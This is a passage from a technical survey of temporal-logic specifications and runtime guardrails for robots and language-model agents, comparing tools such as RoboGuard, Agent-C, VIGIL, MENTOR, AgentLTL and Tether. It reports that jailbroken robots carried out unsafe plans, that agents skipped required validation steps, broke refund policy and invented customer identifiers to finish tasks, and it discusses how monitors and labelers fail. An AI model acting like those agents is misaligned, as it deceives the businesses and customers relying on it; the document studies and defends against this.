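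Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis are generally undecidable for STL, unlike for LTL. Planners therefore simplify the problem. One common method divides time into steps and represents choices by yes-or-no variables. If a robot must reach its charger within 60 seconds and the planner uses steps of a tenth of a second, it needs about 600 variables, one for each moment at which the robot might arrive. This method can find the best plan if the robot's motion and the rules have a simple enough mathematical form, but finer steps and longer formulas add variables. A faster method replaces "highest" and "lowest" with smooth approximations, but the plan it finds may be better only than similar plans.

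Other planners restrict the language. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) leaves out "until", "or" and nested temporal operators so that it can convert each formula into limits on the robot's controls. An engineer can require the robot to reach a particular charger within a minute, but can't write a formula that lets it choose between two chargers.

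### Templates for common requirements

Experts can get even short formulas wrong. Tumova and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must avoid an epoxy floor, and they write this requirement as ¬G epoxy. That formula only requires the robot to be off the epoxy floor for at least one step, so the robot can still drive across it. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy, which requires the robot to be off the epoxy floor at every step.

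*Specification patterns* are tested templates that help engineers avoid such mistakes. The best-known collection is from 1999, when Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, checked their templates against 555 specifications of hardware, software and communication protocols. They matched 511 of them, or 92%. Three patterns made up about 80% of the sample:

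- *Response*: one event always leads to another, as in Rule 4.
- *Universality*: something is always true.
- *Absence*: something never happens, as in Rule 1.

Rule 3 for one transfer is an instance of the *precedence* pattern. Only 26 specifications fit this pattern, and Dwyer and colleagues warn that it doesn't pair events one to one. The sample was not independent of the catalogue, since 304 of the specifications came from the researchers, their collaborators and their students.

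Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, made a similar catalogue for mobile robots. They derived 22 patterns from 245 requirements in the robotics literature. One of their examples is a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write

F(kitchen ∧ F office)

but this also allows the robot to visit the office before the kitchen, as long as it returns to the office later. Their "ordered visit" pattern adds ¬office U kitchen, which rules that out.

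Two of the researchers then independently tried to match 436 English requirements to the patterns. They could express 370 of them, but at least one researcher found 102 of these ambiguous. Both considered the other 268 clear, yet they chose the same patterns for only 112. Engineers therefore still have to agree on what a requirement means, even when the catalogue can express it.

The catalogue also covered 1,154 of 1,251 existing formulas, again 92%, but this figure overstates how well the original patterns fit. Of the 1,216 formulas from one development tool, Spectra, only 424 matched the original patterns or simple combinations of them. Most of the others matched only after the researchers added variants or rewrote formulas that used past operators.

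### Restricted English in FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in restricted English and translates them into temporal logic. A sentence must name a component and a response. It can also include an operating mode, a condition, a probability and a timing. Rule 1 could become

```
whenever alarm Agent shall immediately satisfy !transfer
```

In FRET, a condition with "if" applies only when it becomes true, while one with "whenever" applies for as long as it stays true. With "if" instead of "whenever", the sentence would forbid a transfer at the step when the alarm comes on but allow one at the next step, even though the alarm is still ringing.

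In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) used FRET to formalize 116 requirements for space robots and related aerospace systems. Existing patterns fitted 41 of them. Another 52 were variants of those patterns, and many of these variants added an operating mode. Only two requirements were probabilistic. One stated that the chance of an aircraft leaving the taxiway must be "extremely low". It gave no number, so someone had to choose the limit used in the formalized version, a probability of at most 0.001.

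The researchers also interviewed five experts, who thought that real requirements involve uncertainty more often than this sample suggests. Several wanted quantifiers, which FRET lacks. Without them, a rule that every robot in a swarm must stay in contact with every other robot has to be written out for each pair (propositional expansion), which takes 1,225 copies for 50 robots. The experts also wanted time limits, for example to let a robot enter a forbidden zone briefly before returning to safety.

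### GR(1): faster synthesis for a smaller language

A robot that shares a building with people needs a controller that can respond to whatever they do. LTL synthesis can build one, but takes doubly exponential time. *General Reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1), is a part of LTL for which synthesis is much faster. *Spectra* (2019), which describes the specification language of the same name, explains that a GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Both can contain conditions on the starting state, conditions on every step and conditions that must be true infinitely often. The last kind has the form

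(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ)

For a hospital robot, the assumption might be that the elevator keeps becoming available, and the guarantees might be that the robot keeps visiting the pharmacy and the ward. Without the assumption, no controller could guarantee visits to another floor, because the elevator might never come.

The synthesis algorithm works on the possible states of the robot and its surroundings, without translating the formula into an automaton. For each goal, it looks for states from which the robot can force its way to that goal, or wait for as long as some assumption fails. It then removes states from which the robot can't continue to the next goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues show in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that the number of operations grows with the square of the number of states, where each operation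 handles a whole set of states at once.

The number of states can still be enormous. As *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) points out, this number grows exponentially with the number of atoms, and each additional atom quadruples the bound on the effort.

GR(1) also excludes some useful requirements. For example, a guarantee can't require the robot to eventually dock and stay docked forever, written F G docked. *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) defines each assumption and guarantee by a *deterministic Büchi automaton*, which has only one possible transition at each step and accepts an infinite run if it passes through marked states infinitely often. No such automaton can express F G docked. Suppose one accepted every run in which the robot eventually stays docked. It would then have to reach a marked state whenever the robot stayed docked long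 enough. The robot could wait for that, leave for a moment, dock again, and keep repeating this. The automaton would accept the run, although the robot never stays docked for good.

GR(1) is also limited because it allows only one implication. Suppose the specification assumes that the pharmacy door and the ward door both keep opening. If the pharmacy door stays locked forever, the implication is true whatever the robot does, so the robot may stop visiting the ward as well. A separate implication for each door would prevent this. The robot might even cause an assumption to fail. If it can keep the elevator from becoming available by parking in the doorway, it no longer has to visit anything.

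Many common requirements fit GR(1). *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, by Maoz and Ringert, translates almost all of the 55 LTL templates in Dwyer and colleagues' catalogue into GR(1). Rule 4, for example, becomes the guarantee G F ¬open, where *open* is an added memory atom that is true from a complaint until the next answer. But Menghi and colleagues' results don't show how often robotics engineers need something that GR(1) excludes, because most of the requirements and formulas they tested came from Spectra projects, and Spectra accepts only specifications that fit GR(1).

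### Objects that appear and vanish

STL needs a fixed list of signals, but a camera may detect three people in one frame and five in the next. A program can reduce these detections to a single signal, the distance to the nearest person, which is enough for the 2 m rule but not for "no person stays within 3 m of the robot for more than five seconds". If two people each spend three seconds within 3 m, the second arriving just as the first leaves, the distance to the nearest person stays within 3 m for six seconds, even though neither person has stayed too long. A monitor for this rule has to track each person separately.

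Perception logics add a way to refer to objects. *PerceMon* (2021) presents a monitor for perception systems and a logic with quantifiers over the objects in each frame. Its formulas can refer to an object's tracking number, its class (such as "pedestrian") and the detector's confidence. An extension adds *bounding boxes*, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects. Spatio-temporal perception logic, from *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), also covers three-dimensional shapes and can describe how the geometric relations between objects change over time.

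With these additions, an engineer can write rules such as:

- Every pedestrian detected with a confidence above 0.8 is still detected in the next frame, unless the bounding box was at the edge of the image.
- An object with the same tracking number never changes from a pedestrian into a car.
- If a tracking number disappears in the middle of the image, no new number appears in an overlapping box in the next frame.

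The last rule catches a detector that loses a person and then treats them as someone new. This mistake would also restart the five-second count in the rule about staying close, so the robot could stand beside one person for a minute without a recorded violation.

These logics quantify only over objects that the detector has found. If the detector never detects a pedestrian, a rule about "all pedestrians" does not cover that person, and a monitor will report no violation. To find such errors, engineers need another source of information, such as a second sensor or human-labeled images.

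### Checking plans from language models

Robots increasingly get their plans from language models, and researchers use the same logics to constrain these robots. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) presented an early system for enforcing LTL constraints on such robots. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses STL to state the constraints a robot must operate under.

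A plan can go wrong because the model misunderstood the request. Zuzuárregui and Carpin, in *As You Wish*, work presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, address this problem for farm robots. Their system works in four steps:

1. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 turns the farmer's request into a mission plan, while another writes an LTL formula for the same request. The two exchange nothing except the number of tasks they found.
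2. A program generates example runs that satisfy the formula.
3. GPT-5 judges whether those runs match the request. The researchers chose a model from another company so that it would be less likely to share the first model's mistakes.
4. The model checker SPIN tests whether the plan satisfies the formula.

If a step fails, the system returns the error to one of the first two models, with at most ten retries per mission. The researchers tried 14 missions five times each, and the system succeeded in 63 of the 70 attempts. It succeeded every time on 11 missions, four times on one and only twice on each of the other two. One mission with nested conditions succeeded in all five attempts when its request gave exact values, but in only two when the researchers reworded it with vague terms such as "low".

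The models could agree on an unsafe plan. One farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The robot would have had to leave the field to do this, but the system accepted the mission in all five attempts, even though the models had the field's dimensions. The system uses *co-safe* LTL, in which a finite run can always confirm a formula that holds, so its formulas can't contain "always". They could still have used "until" to require the robot to stay inside the field until it finished the mission. The larger problem was that the system checked the order of the robot's actions but had no standing rule about the field's boundary. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission.

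A check against the request offers even less protection if the request is harmful. A model could write a plan for driving into someone and a formula that requires doing so, and the plan would pass the check.

RoboGuard, a guardrail from 2025, instead starts from safety rules that the user can't change. A separate language model, shielded from the user's prompts, combines these rules with the robot's map of its surroundings and writes temporal logic constraints for the current situation. For example, a general rule against blocking emergency exits could become a formula about one doorway. RoboGuard then uses synthesis to find a plan that satisfies the constraints and stays as close as possible to the user's request. The designers tested it with *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The robots carried out 92% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and fewer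 than 2.5% with it. RoboGuard did not reduce their performance on safe plans.

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check that runs earlier, before a robot plans anything. The system translates a task into LTL and compares the result with a set of safety constraints. On several benchmarks, none of the final formulas violated the constraints. In both systems, the guarantee depends on the formulas. If RoboGuard's map doesn't show that a doorway is an emergency exit, its model may never generate the constraint, and a plan that blocks the exit would then pass.

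## What can current tools state about language-model agents?

Agents that act through tool calls leave a more structured record than robots do. Each call has a name, arguments and a result, so a rule can refer to these without a floor plan or an object detector. Since 2025, several research groups have built languages for writing rules about such records. Rules in the simplest language apply to one call at a time, and the other languages add order, shared values, quantifiers or labels on data. The languages can't all be ranked from weaker to stronger, because some add different features.

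### One call at a time: AgentSpec

AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. Rule 1 could look like this:

```
rule @no_transfer_under_alarm
trigger Transfer
check alarm_on
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to call *Transfer*, AgentSpec evaluates *alarm_on* and, if it is true, stops the agent before the money leaves. An engineer has to write *alarm_on* as ordinary code. AgentSpec can also enforce Rule 3 with a similar function that searches the log for a matching approval, but that function would contain most of the rule. The memory atoms in the section on propositional logic had the same drawback.

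*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents in physical environments, and that each rule added milliseconds of running time.

### Pairs of calls: Agent-C and VIGIL

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has order and matching built into its language. Rule 3 becomes

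```
before(
  transfer(payment=p, account=a, amount=m), True,
  f:approve(payment=p, account=a, amount=m),
  output(f) == "granted"
)
```

This requires an earlier call *f* to the approval tool that had the same payment number, account and amount, and that returned "granted". The word `True` means the rule applies to every transfer. The rule would still let the agent pay twice on one approval.

Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. It translates the rule and the trace into first-order logic, and an SMT solver checks whether the trace would still comply if the call were added. If it wouldn't, Agent-C backtracks and makes the model generate something else, with a penalty on the rejected text. Providers of closed models don't fully expose the probabilities this needs, so with those models Agent-C requests a whole new call instead.

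Rules can also query the database behind the tools. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions forbade this. A rule that compared the two payment methods stopped the refund, and the agent passed the case to a human.

That test came from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated shop and airline customers. Agent-C raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and GPT-5's rate from 83.7% to 100%. Open-weight models averaged 38% without a guardrail, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C guarantees a score of 100% if the formal rules are right, so its effect on completed tasks, discussed below, is more informative.

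Agent-C requires the trace to comply after every step. Rule 4 can't work that way, because every complaint would count as a violation until the agent answered it. An engineer could instead allow the call that ends the session only when no complaint is open.

*VIGIL* has a statement form for such obligations. Its six forms cover patterns that recur in written instructions:

- `abs` forbids an action.
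- `prec` requires something to have happened before an action.
- `resp` requires something to happen after it.
- `bresp` requires that response within a fixed number of events.
- `until` forbids an action between a trigger and whatever resolves it.
- `rslv` judges only the final version of something, such as a file that the agent rewrote several times.

Rule 3 becomes

prec(a ∈ {transfer} ∧ payment = x, a ∈ {approve} ∧ payment = x ∧ o ∼ "granted")

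where *a* is the action, *o* is its output and *x* must be the same payment number in both places. If the trace records when the alarm goes on and off, Rule 1 is an `until` statement that forbids transfers between the two events.

VIGIL blocks a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a precondition. It checks open obligations when the run ends. In either case, the solver identifies the events responsible.

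In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving system. The instructions required it to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using the estimate to mark moving objects, but the agent skipped this step. The final output passed every format check, so the missing step was the only sign of a problem. VIGIL traced the violation to the call that used the unvalidated estimate.

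On 152 labeled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver's answer is exact for the rule and facts it receives, so the missed violations and false alarms must come from translating the instructions or the log, or from the labels. On 216 runs of published agent skills (packages of instructions and tools), VIGIL found 34 confirmed violations. They included a defect in the specifications of NVIDIA's skills, which the maintainer acknowledged.

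### Temporal logic with arguments: MENTOR

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use the full language of finite-trace LTL and let its atoms carry arguments. In their notation, Rule 3 is

¬transfer(p) **W** approved(p)

A formula with the operator **W** ("weak until") forbids the transfer until the approval arrives, or for the whole run if none arrives. Each payment has its own formula, so an approval for payment 71 doesn't permit payment 72. An SMT solver checks conditions on arguments, such as a maximum amount, and can suggest a permitted value when the agent's value fails the check.

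MENTOR evaluates each call before the agent makes it. Before deployment, it turns the rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and its environment chooses the results. It marks calls that break a rule at once, calls that make a later violation unavoidable, and calls that bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. When it blocks a call, it quotes the violated rule and suggests what the agent should do first.

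This gives the payments company a way to enforce Rule 4 on runs that end. MENTOR treats ending the run as a tool call, *done*, and blocks that call while a duty is open. It can't make the agent answer a complaint, however. The agent can still waste time on other calls, so MENTOR lets it stop after a preset number of them.

A task counted as successful only if the agent completed it in all five attempts. On a benchmark of bank tasks, the share of successful tasks rose from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1, from 33% to 80% for Gemma 4, and from 82% to 90% for Qwen3.6, a stronger model. These results cover only tool calls, since MENTOR doesn't check what an agent tells a customer.

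### Quantifiers and scores: AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, add quantifiers over objects that appear in the trace. Rule 4 can be written as

∀c ∈ complaints. G(CalledWith(read, {id: c}) → F CalledWith(answer, {id: c}))

AgentLTL collects the complaint numbers from the trace and checks one copy of the formula for each. This is propositional expansion again, but nobody has to list the numbers in advance. Engineers can also add *open predicates*, which are functions in ordinary code that return true or false.

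AgentLTL can check a finished trace or test each call before it runs. Before a call, it can enforce only rules that an unfinished trace can break, such as "search before answering" or "call this tool at most three times". It can check rules that require something to happen eventually, such as Rule 4 or "call this tool at least three times", only once the run ends.

At the end, AgentLTL computes a compliance score between 0 and 1, which is the total weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight of all rules. The score is useful for comparing models but risky as a safety measure, because an agent could score 0.95 and still have broken Rule 1.

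Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 workflow templates, such as repeating a step until a condition is met or treating the items on a list differently. Each template had five difficulty levels, and the correct solutions took between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic under names like *tool_a*, so a model had to follow the procedure to get the answer. Six runs per template and level gave 360 runs for each model in each of three settings:

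- *Baseline*: the agent runs freely and gets a score at the end.
- *Block-and-warn*: AgentLTL blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but allows the same call if the agent repeats it.
- *Soft-block*: AgentLTL ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
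| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved average compliance for five of the seven models. It lets a repeated call through, so it works as a reminder but doesn't guarantee compliance. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models because it ends the run before the agent can correct its mistake.

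Most violations concerned the order of calls. A model could also follow procedures more closely than another and still answer correctly less often. Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 0.874 but gave the correct answer in only 43% of baseline runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 and was correct in 94%.

The researchers then used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simplified tasks. They tested it on 39 tasks from two templates that they had left out of training. Two improvements stand out, and they measure different things:

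- The share of correct answers rose by about 38 percentage points, from 7.7% to 46.2%, or from 3 tasks to 18.
- The average compliance score rose by 17.5 points, from 0.628 to 0.803.

On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching. The experiment covered only one model, and it doesn't show how much the logical rules contributed, because compliance made up only half of the training reward. The rest came from correct answers and similarity to the ideal trace.

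### Adding up amounts

Rule 5 needs a running total. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which combines finite-trace LTL with counters. ContrAgent can limit the amount of one refund, the number of calls to a tool or a running total over a session. A session total differs from the total for any one-hour period, and Dogwood can compute the latter with its time windows.

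ContrAgent also separates what the agent must do from what it may assume. For example, a contract can require the agent to keep refunds within an authorized limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies that limit. If the service fails, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

### Following data through copies: Tether

An agent that can run shell commands may do things that don't appear in its tool calls. For example, a command that starts a script may read ten files and contact a server. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It uses the operating system's records to infer what the command did. If the policy allows all of it, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

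Its rules refer to labels on data. This one allows uploads of public files only:

```
rule protect_customers :
  on uploadNet(file, host)
  if σ[file, content] ⊑ Public
  then allow else deny "private data"
```

Here σ gives a file's current label, and ⊑ means "no more sensitive than". Suppose the agent uploads a harmless report, copies the customer list over it and runs the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second, because copying gave the report the customer list's label.

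The label also follows the data through any number of further copies. First-order logic can't express chains of every length, but Tether avoids this limit by updating one label at each step instead of examining the whole chain at the end.

Tether can't track exactly how a program uses the data it reads. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contained information from the first, which can cause false alarms. In tests on two benchmarks for coding agents, it blocked every attack within its scope and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through systems that Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases and background services. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data or access, such as writing subtly wrong code.

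Tether's policies are written in Lean, so engineers can prove facts about them before the agent runs. For example, they might prove that the agent can never acquire secret data, however many steps it takes.

### Agents without a shared clock

All these tools assume a single log in a definite order. A company that divides the work among agents on several machines may not have one. Suppose the approval agent's clock is ten seconds fast. The approval agent records an approval at 10:00:05, and the payments agent records the transfer at 10:00:00. The approval actually came five seconds before the transfer, but a monitor that sorts events by timestamp would report a violation of Rule 3.

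Benedikt Bollig's Causal Past Logic addresses this problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, classifies it as a runtime verification method for distributed agent workflows. The *causal past* of a step contains everything that could have influenced it: the same agent's earlier steps, the steps that led to any message it had received, and so on back through the chain of messages. In this logic, Rule 3 requires each transfer to have its approval in its causal past. The rule no longer depends on clocks, and an approval that the payments agent could not have learned about doesn't satisfy it.

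The payments agent's monitor can reach this verdict when the transfer happens if messages carry the necessary information. The monitor must track how recent that information is, because a message that arrives later by a slower route may contain older information.

Rule 1 is harder. If the alarm comes on at another machine and no message about it has arrived, the alarm isn't in the transfer's causal past. A rule about the causal past can require that the latest alarm report to reach the payments agent was "off", but it can't guarantee that the alarm is still off. To guarantee that, the system would have to prevent the alarm's status from changing during a payment, or delay payments until it can confirm the status.

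### Which tool can state which rule?

The table compares six of the tools on the eight rules, assuming that the log records approvals, account verifications, complaints and changes in the alarm. "Direct" means that the tool's own language can express the rule, and "predicate" means that an engineer has to write part of it as code or as a database query. The entries for Rule 4 apply only to runs that end.

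| Rule | AgentSpec | Agent-C | VIGIL | MENTOR | AgentLTL | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No transfer under alarm | predicate | predicate | direct | direct | direct | no |
| 2. Verified accounts only | predicate | direct | direct | direct | direct | no |
| 3. Earlier approval | predicate | direct | direct | direct | direct | no |
| 4. Complaints answered | predicate | predicate | direct | direct | direct | no |
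| 5. $5,000 per hour | predicate | predicate | no | predicate | predicate | no |
| 6. Error chance below 0.1% | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 7. Same decision for both customers | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 8. No harm or deception | predicate | predicate | no | predicate | predicate | no |

Tether's column contains only "no" because its language covers files, network traffic and privileges, so it can't distinguish a bank transfer from any other network request. But its rule about uploads would be hard to write in the other five languages. No tool in the table can express Rule 6, which needs a probabilistic method such as ProbGuard. Rule 7 compares runs, which Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge first-order LTL can't do. For Rule 8, the entry "predicate" means little more than that someone could write a function called *harm*.

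The assumption about the log will often be wrong, because employees will have verified most accounts long before a run starts. Even the tools marked "direct" for Rule 2 may therefore need a database query. AgentDojo isn't the only benchmark without approval events, and on such traces Kekatos and colleagues found that a set of keyword rules would have reached the same verdicts as their general temporal rules. A company may have to improve its logs before it can benefit from a more expressive language.

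### Can an agent still finish its task after a block?

A guardrail that stops every forbidden call may also stop the agent from doing its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The review rates the certainty of this finding as "very low", the lowest of four levels, because it comes from one study on one benchmark and the two percentages have no confidence intervals. This rating means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

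The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, for a total of 2,970 runs. The verifier was the same language model as the agent rather than a formal monitor, with a prompt telling it to check each proposed call against the rules. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through.

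The low rate of safe success wasn't a result of the blocking, because the rate was already close to zero without a verifier:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
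| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success didn't fall in any row. In these figures, the verifier made little difference but at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process. They don't support the review's summary that "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate).

The main problem was that agents invented identifiers. When one customer hesitated to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task without verifying the customer. GPT-OSS-20B used invented identifiers in 93.7% of its shop runs. The 94% interception rate comes from the same model on the same tasks, so it probably leaves out most of these cases.

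Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. AgentLTL can already express a similar rule that every name and number in a final answer must appear in some tool output. A refusal satisfies this rule automatically because it contains nothing to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told two larger models to answer questions about code only from retrieved evidence, most of the additional answers that passed were refusals.

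Other studies found that agents can recover after a block. Agent-C also used τ-bench and likewise counted only tasks completed within the rules as successes. With Agent-C, the success rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. On the shop tasks, the rate for the much smaller Qwen3-32B rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, compared with 37.4% under AgentSpec. The two studies checked different rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But Agent-C's results show that strict enforcement doesn't have to reduce the share of tasks completed within the rules, even for a fairly small model.

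How a guardrail responds to a forbidden call seems to matter a great deal. Agent-C makes the model produce another call, while MENTOR returns an explanation of what is missing. Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec using rules from the same automatic translation process. On one set of office tasks, Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 51% of tasks without a guardrail, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. The researchers attribute much of the difference to MENTOR's advice, since agents under the other guardrails often repeated the same blocked call. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of advice, because MENTOR also used a language model to interpret tool results, while AgentSpec used keywords and text patterns. MENTOR's developers also created the benchmark.

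In real systems, stopping a run can leave a task half finished, a problem these simulations mostly avoid. If a guardrail ends a run after the debit but before the matching credit, the accounts no longer balance, even though every call that went through may have been permitted. Elkoussy and Perez note that the right response to a violation may be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or ask a person, depending on the task. A company therefore has to specify both what counts as a violation and what should happen after one.

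## Who decides whether an atom is true?

Every guardrail in the previous section relies on a program to decide whether each atom is true. For "the agent called the transfer tool", the program only has to read the log. For "this email contains confidential data", it has to judge what the text means, and the logic can't correct a wrong judgment.

The program that sets the atoms is called a *labeling function*, or labeler. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines it as a function that takes everything the agent has received and produced so far and returns the atoms that are now true. It may need the whole history because whether "Send it to her as well" is harmless depends on what "it" refers to. A labeler can be a text search, a trained classifier, a person or a language model, and one rule may need several kinds. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service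 agent must greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before discussing anything else. A text search can find the number, but deciding whether the greeting was warm takes judgment, and two careful people may disagree.

### How labeling errors add up

Suppose a labeler decides whether one atom is true at each step, is right 99% of the time and makes its errors independently. The probability that it labels every step of a 100-step trace correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With five atoms per step, the probability falls to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. To label 95% of 100-step traces entirely correctly with a single atom, the labeler would need an accuracy of about 99.95% per step.

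The effect of a labeling error depends on the formula. Let *leak* be true when the agent emails confidential data to an outsider, and suppose the labeler errs independently on 1% of emails. In a trace of 100 harmless emails, there is a 63% chance that it marks at least one as a leak, which makes a monitor for G ¬leak ("never leak") report a violation that never happened. If exactly one of the 100 emails is a leak, the monitor has only about a 0.4% chance of reporting no violation, though it may flag the wrong email. For F filed ("eventually file the report"), the same error rate can hide a violation. If the agent never files the report, there is a 63% chance that a false label in 100 steps makes the monitor permanently report the rule as satisfied.

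False alarms are an even bigger problem when violations are rare. If one email in 1,000 is a leak, then 100,000 emails contain 100 leaks. The labeler catches about 99 of them but also flags about 999 harmless emails, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

A labeler's errors often aren't independent. If it lacks the information that a project's code name is confidential, it will miss every email that uses the name, and running it again won't help.

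### Language models as labelers

In TRAC, a system by Alamdari and colleagues, a language model labels each step, and an ordinary program tracks the LTL formula by progression, the rewriting method from the section on monitoring. They prove that if the labeler is perfect, no continuation can repair a violation that TRAC reports. The theorem doesn't cover an imperfect labeler, so a second version of TRAC restarts each rule after a verdict to keep one false label from settling the outcome for the rest of the run.

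They tested this version on logs of agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked meals or did simple science experiments in simulations. The rules included delivering one package before another and examining every item in the step after picking it up. For comparison, other language models acted as judges by reading the whole log and the English rules and listing the violations. TRAC scored highest, and even small models used as labelers beat the largest models used as judges. Some judges also received the correct truth value of every atom at every step, but this didn't reliably improve their scores. The judges' main difficulty therefore seems to have been following the order of events rather than recognizing them.

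The comparison favors TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labeling errors, while a judge could also lose points by reading an English rule differently from the person who wrote the formula. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind current ones.

Alamdari and colleagues call language models highly effective labelers, which their results support in two of the three simulations. Accuracy was 98% to 99% on the science tasks and about the same on the cooking tasks, except for the smallest model, which reached 87%. On the truck deliveries, every model scored between 77% and 79%. The largest models did no better there than the smallest, so switching to a stronger model may not be enough to fix a poor labeler.

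Another experiment tested reasoning about time alone by making labeling trivial. Each step of a synthetic trace plainly described a random animal, shape, color and number, and a model had to decide whether the trace satisfied a rule. The simple rule required one event and then another at some later step. Smaller models began to make mistakes when the two events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell nearly to chance as the gap grew toward 1,000 steps. Frontier models handled the simple rule, but their accuracy fell in the same way on a complex rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added rules or described more things at each step. Stating the rule more precisely, or adding its LTL formula, didn't reliably help.

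The models had to work without tools. A monitor for the simple rule only has to store whether the first event has happened, so it handles a gap of 1,000 steps as easily as a gap of one. A model that wrote and ran such a monitor could avoid much of the problem, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest testing this.

TRAC can also step in before a violation. It samples possible continuations of the run over the next three steps to estimate the risk. If the risk is too high, it can choose the safest of several sampled actions, remind the agent of the rule, or take the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of these responses reduced violations, and the agents' task performance didn't drop significantly.

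### A well-formed formula can be the wrong one

Before anyone can label atoms, someone has to write the formula, and companies may want a language model to translate it from English. A program can instantly check that the result is *well-formed*, meaning that it obeys the grammar of the logic. It can't check whether the formula means what its author meant. A model might translate "no transfer without an earlier approval" as

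G(approved → F transfer)

This is well-formed and uses the right atoms, but it requires every approval to lead to a payment and allows payments that nobody approved.

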